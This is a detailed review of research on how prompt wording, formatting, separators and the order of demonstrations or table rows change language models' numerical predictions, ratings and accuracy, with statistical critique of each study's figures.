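Lei and Cooper's *Elicitation Matters* (May 2026) is the most detailed study of how wording affects numerical predictions. It tested seven models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4. A typical prompt listed a few points on a curve and asked for the value of y at a new x, as a bare number with the same precision as the examples. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

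Lei and Cooper kept the points fixed and varied one line of the prompt, which described the function. Three versions said, respectively, that the type of function was unknown, that it was not a straight line, or that it belonged to a named family such as quadratic or sinusoidal, with the general formula. Two others added a true detail about the shape or the exact parameters, and the last named the wrong family.

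They scored the predicted curves in two ways. The first was the root-mean-square error divided by the range of the true curve. The second, which they call the winner rate, measures whether the predictions have the right overall shape. For each set of predictions, they fitted a straight line, a quadratic, a sine wave and a bell curve, and chose the one with the lowest value of

n ln(RSS/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

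Here n is the number of predicted points, RSS is the sum of squared distances between those points and the fitted curve, and K is the number of parameters. The terms containing K penalise flexible curves, which would otherwise be chosen too often. The winner rate is the share of trials in which the chosen family is the true one.

Both scores improved when the prompt named the correct function family and worsened when it named the wrong one. Adding more correct detail raised the winner rate further. The vague hint that the function was not a straight line had little effect on accuracy but could change the models' confidence. GPT-4o and Qwen tended to become more confident as the hints became more specific, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B became less confident when the prompt contained a complicated formula.

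Some of this is a reasonable response to information in the prompt, not instability. A statistician who was told that a curve was bell-shaped, and saw points that fitted a bell curve, would also predict one. The practical danger is that when a prompt includes a user's untested guess about the data, the prediction can reflect that guess and so appear to confirm it.

Asking the model to describe the pattern is not a reliable safeguard. When Lei and Cooper asked for a short description of the curve instead of numbers, the answer sometimes contradicted the model's own predictions. In one trial, the model labelled a visibly rising pattern a decreasing line.

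### One question at a time or all at once

Someone who wants prices for 20 houses can send 20 prompts or ask for a list. Lei and Cooper call these pointwise and joint querying. With separate prompts, each prediction depends only on the data and its own question, so the probability of a whole set of answers is a simple product:

P(y₁ | data) × P(y₂ | data) × … × P(yₘ | data)

In a list, each answer also depends on the answers before it, so the second factor becomes P(y₂ | data, y₁), the third P(y₃ | data, y₁, y₂), and so on. An early mistake can therefore affect every later answer.

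To compare predictions made in a list with those made separately, Lei and Cooper gave six models two points on a curve, told them whether it was bell-shaped or S-shaped, and collected 50 sets of predictions per condition at temperature 1. They then checked whether each predicted point could lie on a curve of the stated family that also passed through the two given points. For a bell curve, they did this by taking the logarithms of the three heights and checking whether a parabola through them opened downwards. Predictions made in a list passed less often than those made separately, so the lists formed coherent curves that were less faithful to the data. Separate predictions also formed coherent curves, even though the model could not see its other answers. Lei and Cooper attribute this to a strong default assumption about what curves look like.

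The choice also affects the uncertainty of totals. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts:

Var(Y₁ + Y₂) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) + 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

Suppose the predicted price of each of two houses has a standard deviation of 10,000. The standard deviation of the total is about 14,100 if the predictions vary independently and 20,000 if they rise and fall together. Two methods could therefore give the same spread for each house in a portfolio but different spreads for the total.

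In *LLM Processes*, by contrast, Requeima and colleagues found that adding each answer to the data for the next question improved predictions, though on only one of their two measures. With Llama-2-70B and a curve combining a line and a cosine, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from −0.685 to −0.968, while the MAE barely changed, from 0.070 to 0.072. The likelihood formula scores each true value given the true values before it, whereas a model writing a list has only its own earlier answers in their place. If the aim is accurate individual numbers, neither study gives a reason to prefer the list, except that it takes less computation.

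### Warning the model that the data are insufficient

In some prompts, Lei and Cooper warned that "many functions of the stated family can still fit the observations". As a control, they used an irrelevant warning that colour, texture and smell can matter when discussing food. They measured the effect with optimal transport distance, the least average movement needed to turn one collection of predicted curves into another.

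When the models answered questions separately, the relevant warning shifted their predictions substantially, mostly by spreading them out. The irrelevant warning, a control whose uninformative wording should not change the predictions, left them close to those from the plain prompt. When the models answered in a list, the relevant warning had much less effect.

To judge whether the extra spread was in the right places, Lei and Cooper estimated how uncertain a model should be. They generated many random curves from the stated family, kept those that passed close enough to the known points, and calculated the variance of the remaining curves at each x. A high variance means that the known points leave a wide range of values possible at that x.

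They measured the model's own uncertainty in two ways: by the variance of its repeated answers, and by the average of −ln p over the tokens of the number, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If a number has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, that average is 0.458, and e to the power of −0.458 gives a confidence of 0.63. The final score, uncertainty alignment, is the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the variance of the surviving curves. It is 1 if the model is always more uncertain where the data constrain the curve less.

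With the plain prompt, alignment was often weak or even negative. The warning improved it when the models answered questions separately, but much less when they answered in a list. The warning adds no information, since anyone who understands bell curves knows that two points don't determine one. An ideal forecaster would already have allowed for this, so the improvement is a sign that the models are sensitive to wording, even though the sensitivity helped here.

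### Confidence that falls and then recovers

In another experiment, Lei and Cooper revealed 20 points on a curve one at a time. After each point, they asked the model for predictions at 41 positions and averaged its confidence. They tested ten curves from each of six families and presented each curve's points in five ways, for a total of 300 runs. Three of the five ways used the same points in different orders, with the most informative first, the least informative first or at random. The other two included a false point at step 11 or step 19, placed where the earlier points left the least doubt.

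Confidence fell at first and then recovered. It reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first, and later when the least informative came first. A false point sharply reduced accuracy, and the models recovered least when it appeared at step 19, with only one point left.

Lei and Cooper argue that extra points can only rule out curves, so a fall in confidence must come from a change in the model's beliefs. They compared the models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and its uncertainty shrank steadily. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because with fixed settings a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the points are and not on their values, so a surprising value cannot increase it.

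A sensible forecaster can lose confidence as possibilities are ruled out. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance to a straight line that predicts 2, and 5% each to two curves that predict 4 and 8. The standard deviation of the prediction is about 1.4. If a new point rules out the line, the two curves get 50% each and the standard deviation rises to 2. The dip in confidence is therefore not a fault in itself. The more serious finding is that the models could end up in different states after seeing the same points in different orders, which no correct method would do.

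### Which experiment to try next

Engineers use such predictions to choose experiments. In Bayesian optimisation, a model predicts the result of each candidate experiment, and the program tries the one with the best combination of predicted result and uncertainty. Uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour because the candidate might turn out to be excellent. Regret measures failure as the gap between the best possible result and the best one found so far.

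Lei and Cooper used GPT-4o to search the Branin function, a standard test surface with two inputs, without naming it in the prompt. Each run began with 5 known points and tested 3 more in each of 10 rounds. When asked separate questions, GPT-4o achieved lower regret than a Gaussian process. The researchers then altered the surface to move its best points, and started the search where the old and new surfaces had nearly equal values. GPT-4o's advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had relied on familiarity with the original. Asking separately worked better than asking for a list, and on the altered surface the warning about insufficient data helped further.

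The other two tasks were more realistic. In one, Qwen3.5-397B chose settings for XGBoost, a widely used prediction program. In the other, GPT-5.4 chose the thickness and porosity of a battery electrode from 200 simulated designs. The table gives the average regret at the end of ten runs. SMAC3 and TPE are established optimisation methods.

| Method | XGBoost settings | Battery design |
|---|---|---|
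| SMAC3 | 0.0043 | 0.0574 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0087 | 0.2718 |
| Language model, separate questions | 0.0107 | 0.1310 |
| Language model, one list | 0.0108 | – |
| Language model, separate questions with physics guidance | – | 0.0500 |
| Random choice | 0.0141 | 0.2696 |
| TPE | 0.0217 | 0.2284 |

On the XGBoost task, asking separate questions led to faster progress early on, but the two methods performed about equally by the end. On the battery task, adding one paragraph to the prompt cut the regret by more than half. Lei and Cooper also call this paragraph a warning, but it contained facts about batteries, such as that lower porosity improves energy density at low discharge rates, along with an instruction, partly in capitals, to pay close attention. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the facts from that of the emphasis, so the improvement is weak evidence of sensitivity to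 phrasing.

Ten runs with the guidance and ten without it is also a small sample. GPT-5.4 found the best design in eight runs with the guidance and five without it, and a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the guidance had no effect.

### Separators, brackets and line breaks

Layout should be the clearest example of a prompt feature that adds no information. In 2024, Requeima and colleagues tested six ways of writing pairs of x and y values on three curves, with ten random sets of points for each curve. These are the MAEs for Llama-2-70B, with the number of known points in brackets.

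| Layout | S-shaped curve (10) | Quadratic (20) | Line plus cosine (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma within pairs, nothing between them | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Letters x and y before the values | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.087 |
| Comma within pairs, new line between them | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.074 |
| The same, with a space after the comma | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.074 |
| Pairs in brackets | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
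| "x=" and "y=" labels, new line between pairs | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.074 |

The worst layout has no separator between pairs, so a person would have trouble reading it too. Requeima and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to format and that a prompt needs two separators, one within pairs and one between them. The last four rows mostly support this. For the line plus cosine, the error is the same to three decimal places, but for the quadratic it is 25% higher with brackets than with labels, a gap of nearly three standard errors.

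The scale of the values also affected the error. The researchers rescaled the same curves to different ranges, then converted the errors back to a common scale. With Llama-2-7B and the line plus cosine, the MAE was 0.065 when the values ran from 0 to 1, 0.075 from 0 to 10, and 0.084 from −1,000 to 1,000. They attribute the increase to the extra digits and minus signs that the model has to write. If so, a model might predict a price differently when it is given in thousands than when it is written out in full.

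Formatting has much larger effects in research on language tasks, which measures the share of correct answers rather than numerical error. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) changed only the character separating the examples in a prompt and tested 30 options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 64.2% to 80.2%, a spread of about 16 percentage points, only slightly less than the 18 points of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the spread for four open-weight models was only 2 to 10 points.

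GPT-4o's spread of 46 points overstates the typical effect. Its average over the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the result for "?" alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A question mark is also a poor neutral separator, because it can suggest doubt after a worked answer. Su and colleagues found that naming the separator at the start of the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's average score on a test of common sense from 52.2% to 77.8%. This suggests that the model had scored lower partly because it had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began, as with the run-together pairs above.

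The best-known figure in this field comes from 2023, when Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that formatting could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on a set of language tasks. The review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) lists separators, capital letters and spacing among the formatting choices they varied. Neither the 76 points nor the 46 can be converted into an error in a predicted price, because a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test counts as a complete failure, while a predicted price can be off by any amount.

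### Rewording the request

Testing paraphrases is harder than testing separators because two sentences seldom mean exactly the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people rate how far pairs of reworded instructions to an AI judge called for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which the study treats as highly equivalent, but the AI judges' verdicts still agreed poorly across the versions. Some of that disagreement may come from small differences in meaning. The same problem affects *When Stability Fails* (2026), where two similar prompts for choosing genes differed slightly in emphasis.

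*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on school mathematics problems and other test questions, each reworded about 20 times on average. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school problems as originally written, but only 38.2% under every wording. The second figure is a demanding measure because a single wrong answer on any wording counts as a failure. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 4.4% chance of spoiling a correct answer, the score would fall just as far. Some rewordings also changed more than the phrasing, for instance by adding a persona or removing content, and language models, not people, checked that the correct answer stayed the same. Thakur and colleagues ran each wording once at temperature 0, so some of the changes may be run-to-run noise.

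Wording appears to have a smaller effect in tests that ask for an estimate rather than the solution to a problem. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly each feature in a dataset should affect an outcome such as house prices. Measured against the true coefficients, the errors from different paraphrases had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. If the errors under two wordings have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √(2(1 − r)) times that value, where r is the correlation. The multiplier is 40% at a correlation of 0.92 and 14% at 0.99.

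Much of even that difference may be noise. Errors correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 across repeated requests and between the two companies' models, so rewording apparently changed the answers little more than repeating the request did. However, a correlation would not reveal a shift that raised every estimate by the same amount. Removing the feature names, which takes away information as rewording does not, had a far greater effect. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 gave every feature an expected effect of zero.

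*KairosAgent* (2026) reports an even smaller effect in a system that forecasts time series partly from a written description of their shape. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash paraphrased the descriptions, the mean absolute error rose from 0.553 to 0.554 on an air-quality dataset and from 0.307 to 0.308 on a second dataset. However, neither these averages nor Zou and Liu's correlations measure how far a single forecast moves when only the phrasing changes. Studies of questions about future events, which a later section covers, come closer to measuring this because they compare the probabilities a model gives for the same event.

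## The order of the examples

A change of wording can give a model a good reason to change its prediction, but a change in the order of the demonstrations usually cannot. If the three house sales in the opening example are independent of one another, the sequence in which someone lists them carries no information about the price of a fourth house. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable. For exchangeable demonstrations d₁ to dₙ, a correct prediction for a new case x satisfies

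P(y | x, d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) = P(y | x, the same demonstrations in any other order)

Monthly sales figures are not exchangeable, because a trend depends on their order, but most sets of solved examples are.

There are n! ways to arrange n demonstrations: 24 for four, about 3.6 million for ten and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ for 25, so researchers can try every order only for very small sets. In the Minnesota experiment, reversing ten demonstrations raised GPT-4o-mini's error by 69%, but the experiment tested only one reversal of one set.

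### Early evidence from GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) arranged four sentences from film reviews, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders. They used each order as a prompt for labelling new sentences with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, in sizes from 0.1 billion to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

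Larger models were steadier only on some tasks. On the film reviews, accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points with the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 and 0.6 with the 175-billion-weight version. On a test of whether sentences are subjective or objective, the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

Good orders did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 possible orders of the four examples by accuracy, the rankings for the two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

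With most of the failing prompts, the model gave far too many sentences the same label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified two biases that produce this. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples and labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the 2.7-billion-weight model labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative, so the most recent label influenced it more than the most frequent one. Reordering four examples raised this model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

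The same biases appeared when the model was asked for a fact. It repeated an answer from one of the four examples for 50.2% of the questions, but such an answer was correct for only 24.7%. It overused the last example's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first's by 8.5. A similar bias in the house-price prompt would pull the prediction towards the last sale, at 440,000, but Zhao and colleagues did not test numerical targets.

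Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The user replaces the new case with a meaningless input, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. The user then divides each label's probability for a new case by that label's probability for "N/A". A review with a 60% probability of being positive gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected label is negative. When Lu and colleagues tried this on the largest GPT-2, accuracy rose considerably, but the differences between orders remained large.

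### Ten 2026 models on a five-point scale

The best recent evidence comes from *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, published in August 2026. The researchers asked ten models from seven companies to rate film-review sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with reasoning disabled or set to a minimum. Each prompt contained 25 examples, five for each rating, and the models rated the same 200 sentences under every arrangement of the examples that was tested.

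They varied three aspects of the prompt, one at a time:

- **Label order:** they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, and changed the demonstrations to match. They converted the answers back before comparing them.
- **Demonstration order:** they used the original order, another random order, an order from the lowest rating to the highest, and the reverse.
- **Placement:** they put the demonstrations before the new sentence, after it, or half on each side.

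The first three columns of figures show the percentage of ratings that at least one arrangement changed under greedy decoding. The last two columns come from separate runs at temperature 0.7, where the researchers compared two runs of the same prompt with two runs that differed in label order.

| Model | Label order | Demonstration order | Placement | Identical prompt, 0.7 | Label order, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
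| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
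| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Changing the order of the demonstrations gives flip rates of 10% to 33%, within an overall range of 8.5% to 61.5%.

The 61.5% also comes from a prompt that few people would write. The demonstrations follow the new sentence, so the blank for the answer is near the top and the prompt ends with a demonstration that is already labeled. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points with this layout. The layout may have made it hard to identify which sentence to rate, much as the missing separators in the previous section made it hard to tell where one example ended.

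### How much of the movement is noise

For six of the ten models at temperature 0.7, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than repeating the prompt did. The exceptions were the two DeepSeek models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3. These four also generated the most hidden text before answering, between 156 and 512 tokens per reply, which may explain why three of them had the highest noise.

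The evidence that label order also affects the four exceptions is weak. The researchers argue that it does because these models' ratings changed under greedy decoding, which they treat as deterministic. On commercial services, however, the batching described in the first section can change a greedy answer. The researchers also sent every request through OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to different providers, so two requests to one model may have run on different hardware.

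They did not repeat the noise comparison for demonstration order, but their figures allow a rough check. A rating counts as changed if any of three alternative orders disagrees with the original, so noise alone could produce at most three times the flip rate between two identical runs. For GPT-5.4 this limit is 15% and the measured rate is 18%. For Llama 4 Maverick the limit is 18% and the measured rate is 33%. The measured rate also exceeds the limit for both Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, but not for the other four models. The check is strict, since answers should vary more at temperature 0.7 than under greedy decoding. However, 200 sentences give only an imprecise estimate of the noise, and the margin for GPT-5.4 is small.

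### How far a rating moves

A flip on this scale is a change in a number, and a change from 3 to 4 matters less than one from 1 to 5. The researchers do not report the sizes of the changes, but we can estimate them for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model they tested in more detail.

In one test, merging the five ratings into two, positive and negative, raised accuracy by 43.85 percentage points and lowered the MAE by 0.4934. With two categories, every error counts as one, so the MAE equals the share of wrong answers. On the five-point scale, the MAE must therefore have exceeded the share of wrong answers by 0.4934 − 0.4385 = 0.055. That share was at least 0.4385, since merging the ratings reduced it by that amount, so the average wrong rating was at most 1 + 0.055/0.4385 = 1.13 points from the correct rating.

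Nearly all wrong ratings were therefore off by one point. Two ratings of the same sentence cannot be further apart than the sum of their errors, so most flips probably moved the rating by one point, and some by two. One point is a quarter of the scale's range. Larger moves are possible when the scale is reversed, because a model that answers 5 both times has switched from very positive to very negative.

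### What made the ratings more or less stable

The researchers used Qwen3-8B as a baseline, changed one feature at a time and averaged the results over up to five datasets, including business reviews and offensive posts. Qwen3-8B was less stable than most of the ten larger models. Sorting the examples from lowest to highest alone changed 30.8% of its answers. The table shows how some of the features affected its accuracy and flip rates, in percentage points.

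| Change | Accuracy | Label order | Lowest rating first | Highest rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories instead of five | +25.0 | −16.3 | −32.4 | −26.4 |
| Two categories instead of five | +43.9 | −17.3 | −47.4 | −35.6 |
| Labels such as "Option_3" instead of "3" | +6.5 | +0.5 | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| Tab instead of colon before each value | −4.4 | +0.3 | +9.6 | +15.6 |
| Question instead of command | −3.6 | +4.0 | +0.7 | +20.5 |
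| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | +3.0 | +9.4 | −8.8 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B instead of Qwen3-8B | +13.4 | −7.0 | −20.8 | −17.6 |

The researchers conclude that only reducing the number of categories consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Much of that gain follows automatically from having fewer categories. If a model alternates between "negative" and "very negative", merging the two hides the change without making the model any steadier. A user who needs a precise number cannot merge categories. Switching to Gemma 4 12B also improved accuracy and every flip rate in the table while keeping all five categories.

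Replacing a colon with a tab, or a command with a question, made the model more sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, so the effects of layout and order are not additive. The effects varied widely between datasets, and the average increase of 20.5 points has a standard deviation of 16.1.

Two other changes made predictions much more sensitive to label order. Removing the description of the scale raised the flip rate by 48.8 points, which is understandable because only the demonstrations then showed that 1 meant very positive, contrary to the usual convention. Using words instead of numbers as labels raised it by 59.5 points, to about 72%. That is harder to believe, because "positive" means the same thing wherever it appears in a list. A flip rate that high suggests that the reversal changed more than the order, perhaps by attaching the opposite word to each demonstration.

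### Corrections that did not work

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* also tested several remedies on Qwen3-8B. Contextual calibration, the "N/A" method from 2021, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the label-order flip rate by 3.3 points. PriDe uses ten cases to estimate the model's preference for each position on the scale, then divides it out. It raised accuracy by 0.9 points but also raised the flip rate by 0.7 points.

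Replacing ratings with comparisons lowered accuracy by 8.9 points and raised the label-order flip rate by 27.8 points. The researchers asked the model whether the new sentence was more positive than each of the 25 demonstrations, presenting each pair in both orders (50 requests per sentence), and converted the answers into a rating. Asking the model to insert the new sentence into a sorted list of unlabelled sentences lowered accuracy by 27.6 points.

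The researchers also averaged the ratings from two label orders, or from two demonstration orders. Accuracy fell slightly, by 1.1 points for label orders and 0.4 points for demonstration orders. They could not calculate a flip rate for the averages because averaging combined the answers they would have compared, so the test doesn't show whether averaging makes ratings more stable.

One method that did help was to show the model one labelled sentence for each rating and ask which was closest to the new one. The researchers repeated this with five groups of sentences and took the most common answer. The label-order flip rate fell by 18.1 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.7. Some of the improvement may come from voting, since the most common of five answers is likely to be steadier than a single answer however you ask the question.

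Finally, they combined the settings that had worked best for Qwen3-8B and tried them on three other small models. They emphasise that the combinations transferred unevenly, but they measured this against Qwen3-8B. One combination, which used neutral labels and one demonstration per category, looks more encouraging when each model is compared with its own baseline. The flip rate from putting the highest ratings first fell from 27.0% to 15.4% for Ministral 3 8B, from 18.1% to 13.6% for Gemma 3 12B and from 15.8% to 9.5% for Granite 4 8B. Accuracy changed by less than three points. However, the label-order flip rate rose for Gemma and doubled for Granite.

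### Order compared with the choice of examples

People who write prompts usually put more effort into choosing demonstrations than into arranging them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured which of the two affects accuracy more. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and arranged each set in the same ten ways. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i in arrangement j, their two measures are

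order sensitivity = average over sets i of std(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ₁₀)

selection sensitivity = average over arrangements j of std(a₁ⱼ, …, a₁₀ⱼ)

To define "the same arrangement" for different sets of examples, they sorted each set, either alphabetically or by label and then alphabetically, and then applied the same shuffle to each sorted list.

Averaged over 15 models and seven datasets, order sensitivity was 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225. Rearranging a set of demonstrations therefore changed accuracy by almost as much as replacing the set. Most of the models were small open-weight ones with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The only commercial model, GPT-5 Nano, was more sensitive to order (0.0234) than to selection (0.0198). On the two sets of mathematics problems, which often have numerical answers, order mattered less than selection (0.0139 against 0.0220 on GSM8K, and 0.0168 against 0.0223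 on MATH). Both measures include run-to-run noise, which makes the two sensitivities look more alike than they are.

A spread of two percentage points sounds much milder than flip rates of 10% to 33%, but the two are compatible, because gains and losses cancel out in an accuracy score. We can work out how many changes a spread of two points allows. Suppose that switching between two orders changes the result on a share f of N questions, and that each change is independently as likely to be a gain as a loss. The standard deviation of the accuracy across orders is then

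√(f / 2N)

Li and colleagues used 500 test questions. Setting the expression equal to 0.0197 gives f = 0.39, so we would expect their average spread if each switch of order changed the result on 39% of the questions. If all the changes went in the same direction, about 3% would be enough to produce the same spread. The true share could lie anywhere between these figures, and we cannot narrow it down from the accuracy scores alone. Those scores also do not reflect cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

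### Searching for a good order

If order matters, a user could try many orders and keep the best. Li and colleagues tested 128 random orders on a development set of up to 1,000 labelled questions, separate from the test. They then compared the order that scored best on this set with the order that scored best on the test itself. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. For problems where the model writes out an answer, trying 64 to 100 orders reached over 95%. About 250 development questions were enough.

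These percentages make the search look more effective than it was, because an average order already scores close to the best one. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8% with an average order, 66.9% with the chosen one and 69.6% with the best. The chosen order therefore reached 96% of the best score, but an average order already reached 95%, and the search closed less than a third of the gap between average and best. The search helped most where the model was very unstable. On DBPedia, which asks for the topic of a text, it raised the same model's accuracy from 32.6% to 63.7%.

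The best orders did not transfer between datasets. On MATH, the best order for GSM8K gave an average accuracy of 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for MATH's own best order. On GSM8K, the best order for MATH scored 40.0%, the same as a random order. This is unsurprising because the two datasets use different demonstrations. An "order" here is a rule such as putting the alphabetically third example first, and there is no reason it should help with a new set of examples. The 2021 comparison of GPT-3 models is stronger evidence that good orders do not transfer, because it kept the demonstrations the same and changed only the model.

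Lu and colleagues also proposed a way to search for good orders without labelled questions. They had the model generate test sentences and chose the orders that made its predicted labels most evenly spread. On the same five-point film ratings that the 2026 study used, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights from 35.3% to 43.2%, compared with 48.0% for the best orders. The method relies on bad orders making the model predict some labels too often, and it would favour the wrong orders if the true labels were very uneven.

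### Many cases in one prompt

The order of the cases that a model has to analyse can also affect its answer, for example when someone pastes in 2,000 customer reviews and asks whether most are favourable. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 15 models on this kind of task in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*. Each prompt contained 2,000 short texts, 1,100 from one category and 900 from another, and the model had to name the larger category. The pairs of categories included positive and negative sentiment, people and places, and odd and even answers to arithmetic problems.

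The individual texts were easy to classify, since the researchers kept only those that two models had classified correctly one at a time. They calculate that even a model that made independent errors and classified single texts with 90% accuracy would count an average of 1,080 texts in the larger category, with a standard deviation of 13.4. Its chance of counting fewer than 1,000 would be about one in a billion.

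The models' answers depended heavily on the order of the examples. The researchers tried seven arrangements, including a random order and ones with all the majority texts first, last or in the middle. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst arrangements was 40 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 for GPT-5.4 nano and about 90 for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 26B. Two models gave so few usable answers that their figures mean little.

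Comparing the best of seven arrangements with the worst exaggerates the effect, because some gap would appear by chance. With about 30 runs per arrangement, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 20 points. The measured gaps are at least twice that, and they follow a pattern. The models generally did best when the majority came first, and over half of those compared did worst when it was in the middle.

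Some models wrote out reasoning that suggests why. Chen and colleagues read 222 passages of reasoning that led to wrong answers, and 72% mainly discussed texts from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. In one case, gpt-oss-120b listed 550 names of people, reached a place name at number 551 and concluded that the remaining 1,450 entries were places, although the last 550 were people again.

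Telling the models to process every text or to count in batches did not solve the problem. Gaps of 43 to 74 points remained across three models and all the prompts the researchers tried. Giving Qwen3.6-35B up to 100,000 tokens for its reply instead of 20,000 cut the share of unusable answers from 34% to 1%, but the gap fell only from 62 to 50 points. The effect also appeared with as few as 100 texts. The models could classify the texts individually, so a user would avoid this source of error by sending them one at a time and counting the answers with an ordinary program.

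### Random and worst-case table orders

The researchers in the counting study chose their orders deliberately, but a user could produce the same orders by accident because sorted data is common. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested random reordering separately from a search for the most damaging order. The researchers rearranged the rows and columns of small tables, typically ten rows by four or five columns, keeping each heading with its column, and then asked models questions about the tables. Gemini 2.5, which was not given the table, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with the correct answer.

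The researchers compared one random shuffle with the most damaging of 20 shuffles for each question. For models with public weights, they also ran a gradient search, which uses the model's internal calculations to find an order that makes the correct answer less probable. The search starts with a grid of weights that blends several orders, adjusts the weights step by step, then picks the nearest real order. The table gives the average scores on two datasets, WTQ and TATQA, where about 40% of the questions have numerical answers.

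| Model and dataset | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WTQ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, WTQ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5, WTQ | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | – |
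| GPT-4o, WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | – |

A single random shuffle caused most of the drop in the open-weight models' scores. This is puzzling, because the original order should have no advantage over any other if order is irrelevant. On WTQ, one shuffle lowered Llama's score by a third, to 0.31, while the worst of 20 shuffles lowered it only slightly further, to 0.29. If each shuffle had made a different third of the correct answers wrong, almost none would have stayed correct through all 20. The shuffles must therefore have changed largely the same answers.

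Some of those questions may depend on the original order. Dong and colleagues searched for keywords such as "first", "last" and "top", checked the matches by hand and removed questions that refer to the order, but they could have missed a question about which event came "next". The models may also have seen the tables in their original order during training. In either case, the drop from the first column to the second would overstate how much the models' answers vary between arbitrary orders.

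Reversing the columns of the tables in WTQ lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.95 to 0.82, while reversing the rows lowered it only to 0.91. A prompt presents a table row by row, so moving a column changes the sequence within every row, whereas moving a row leaves each row intact.

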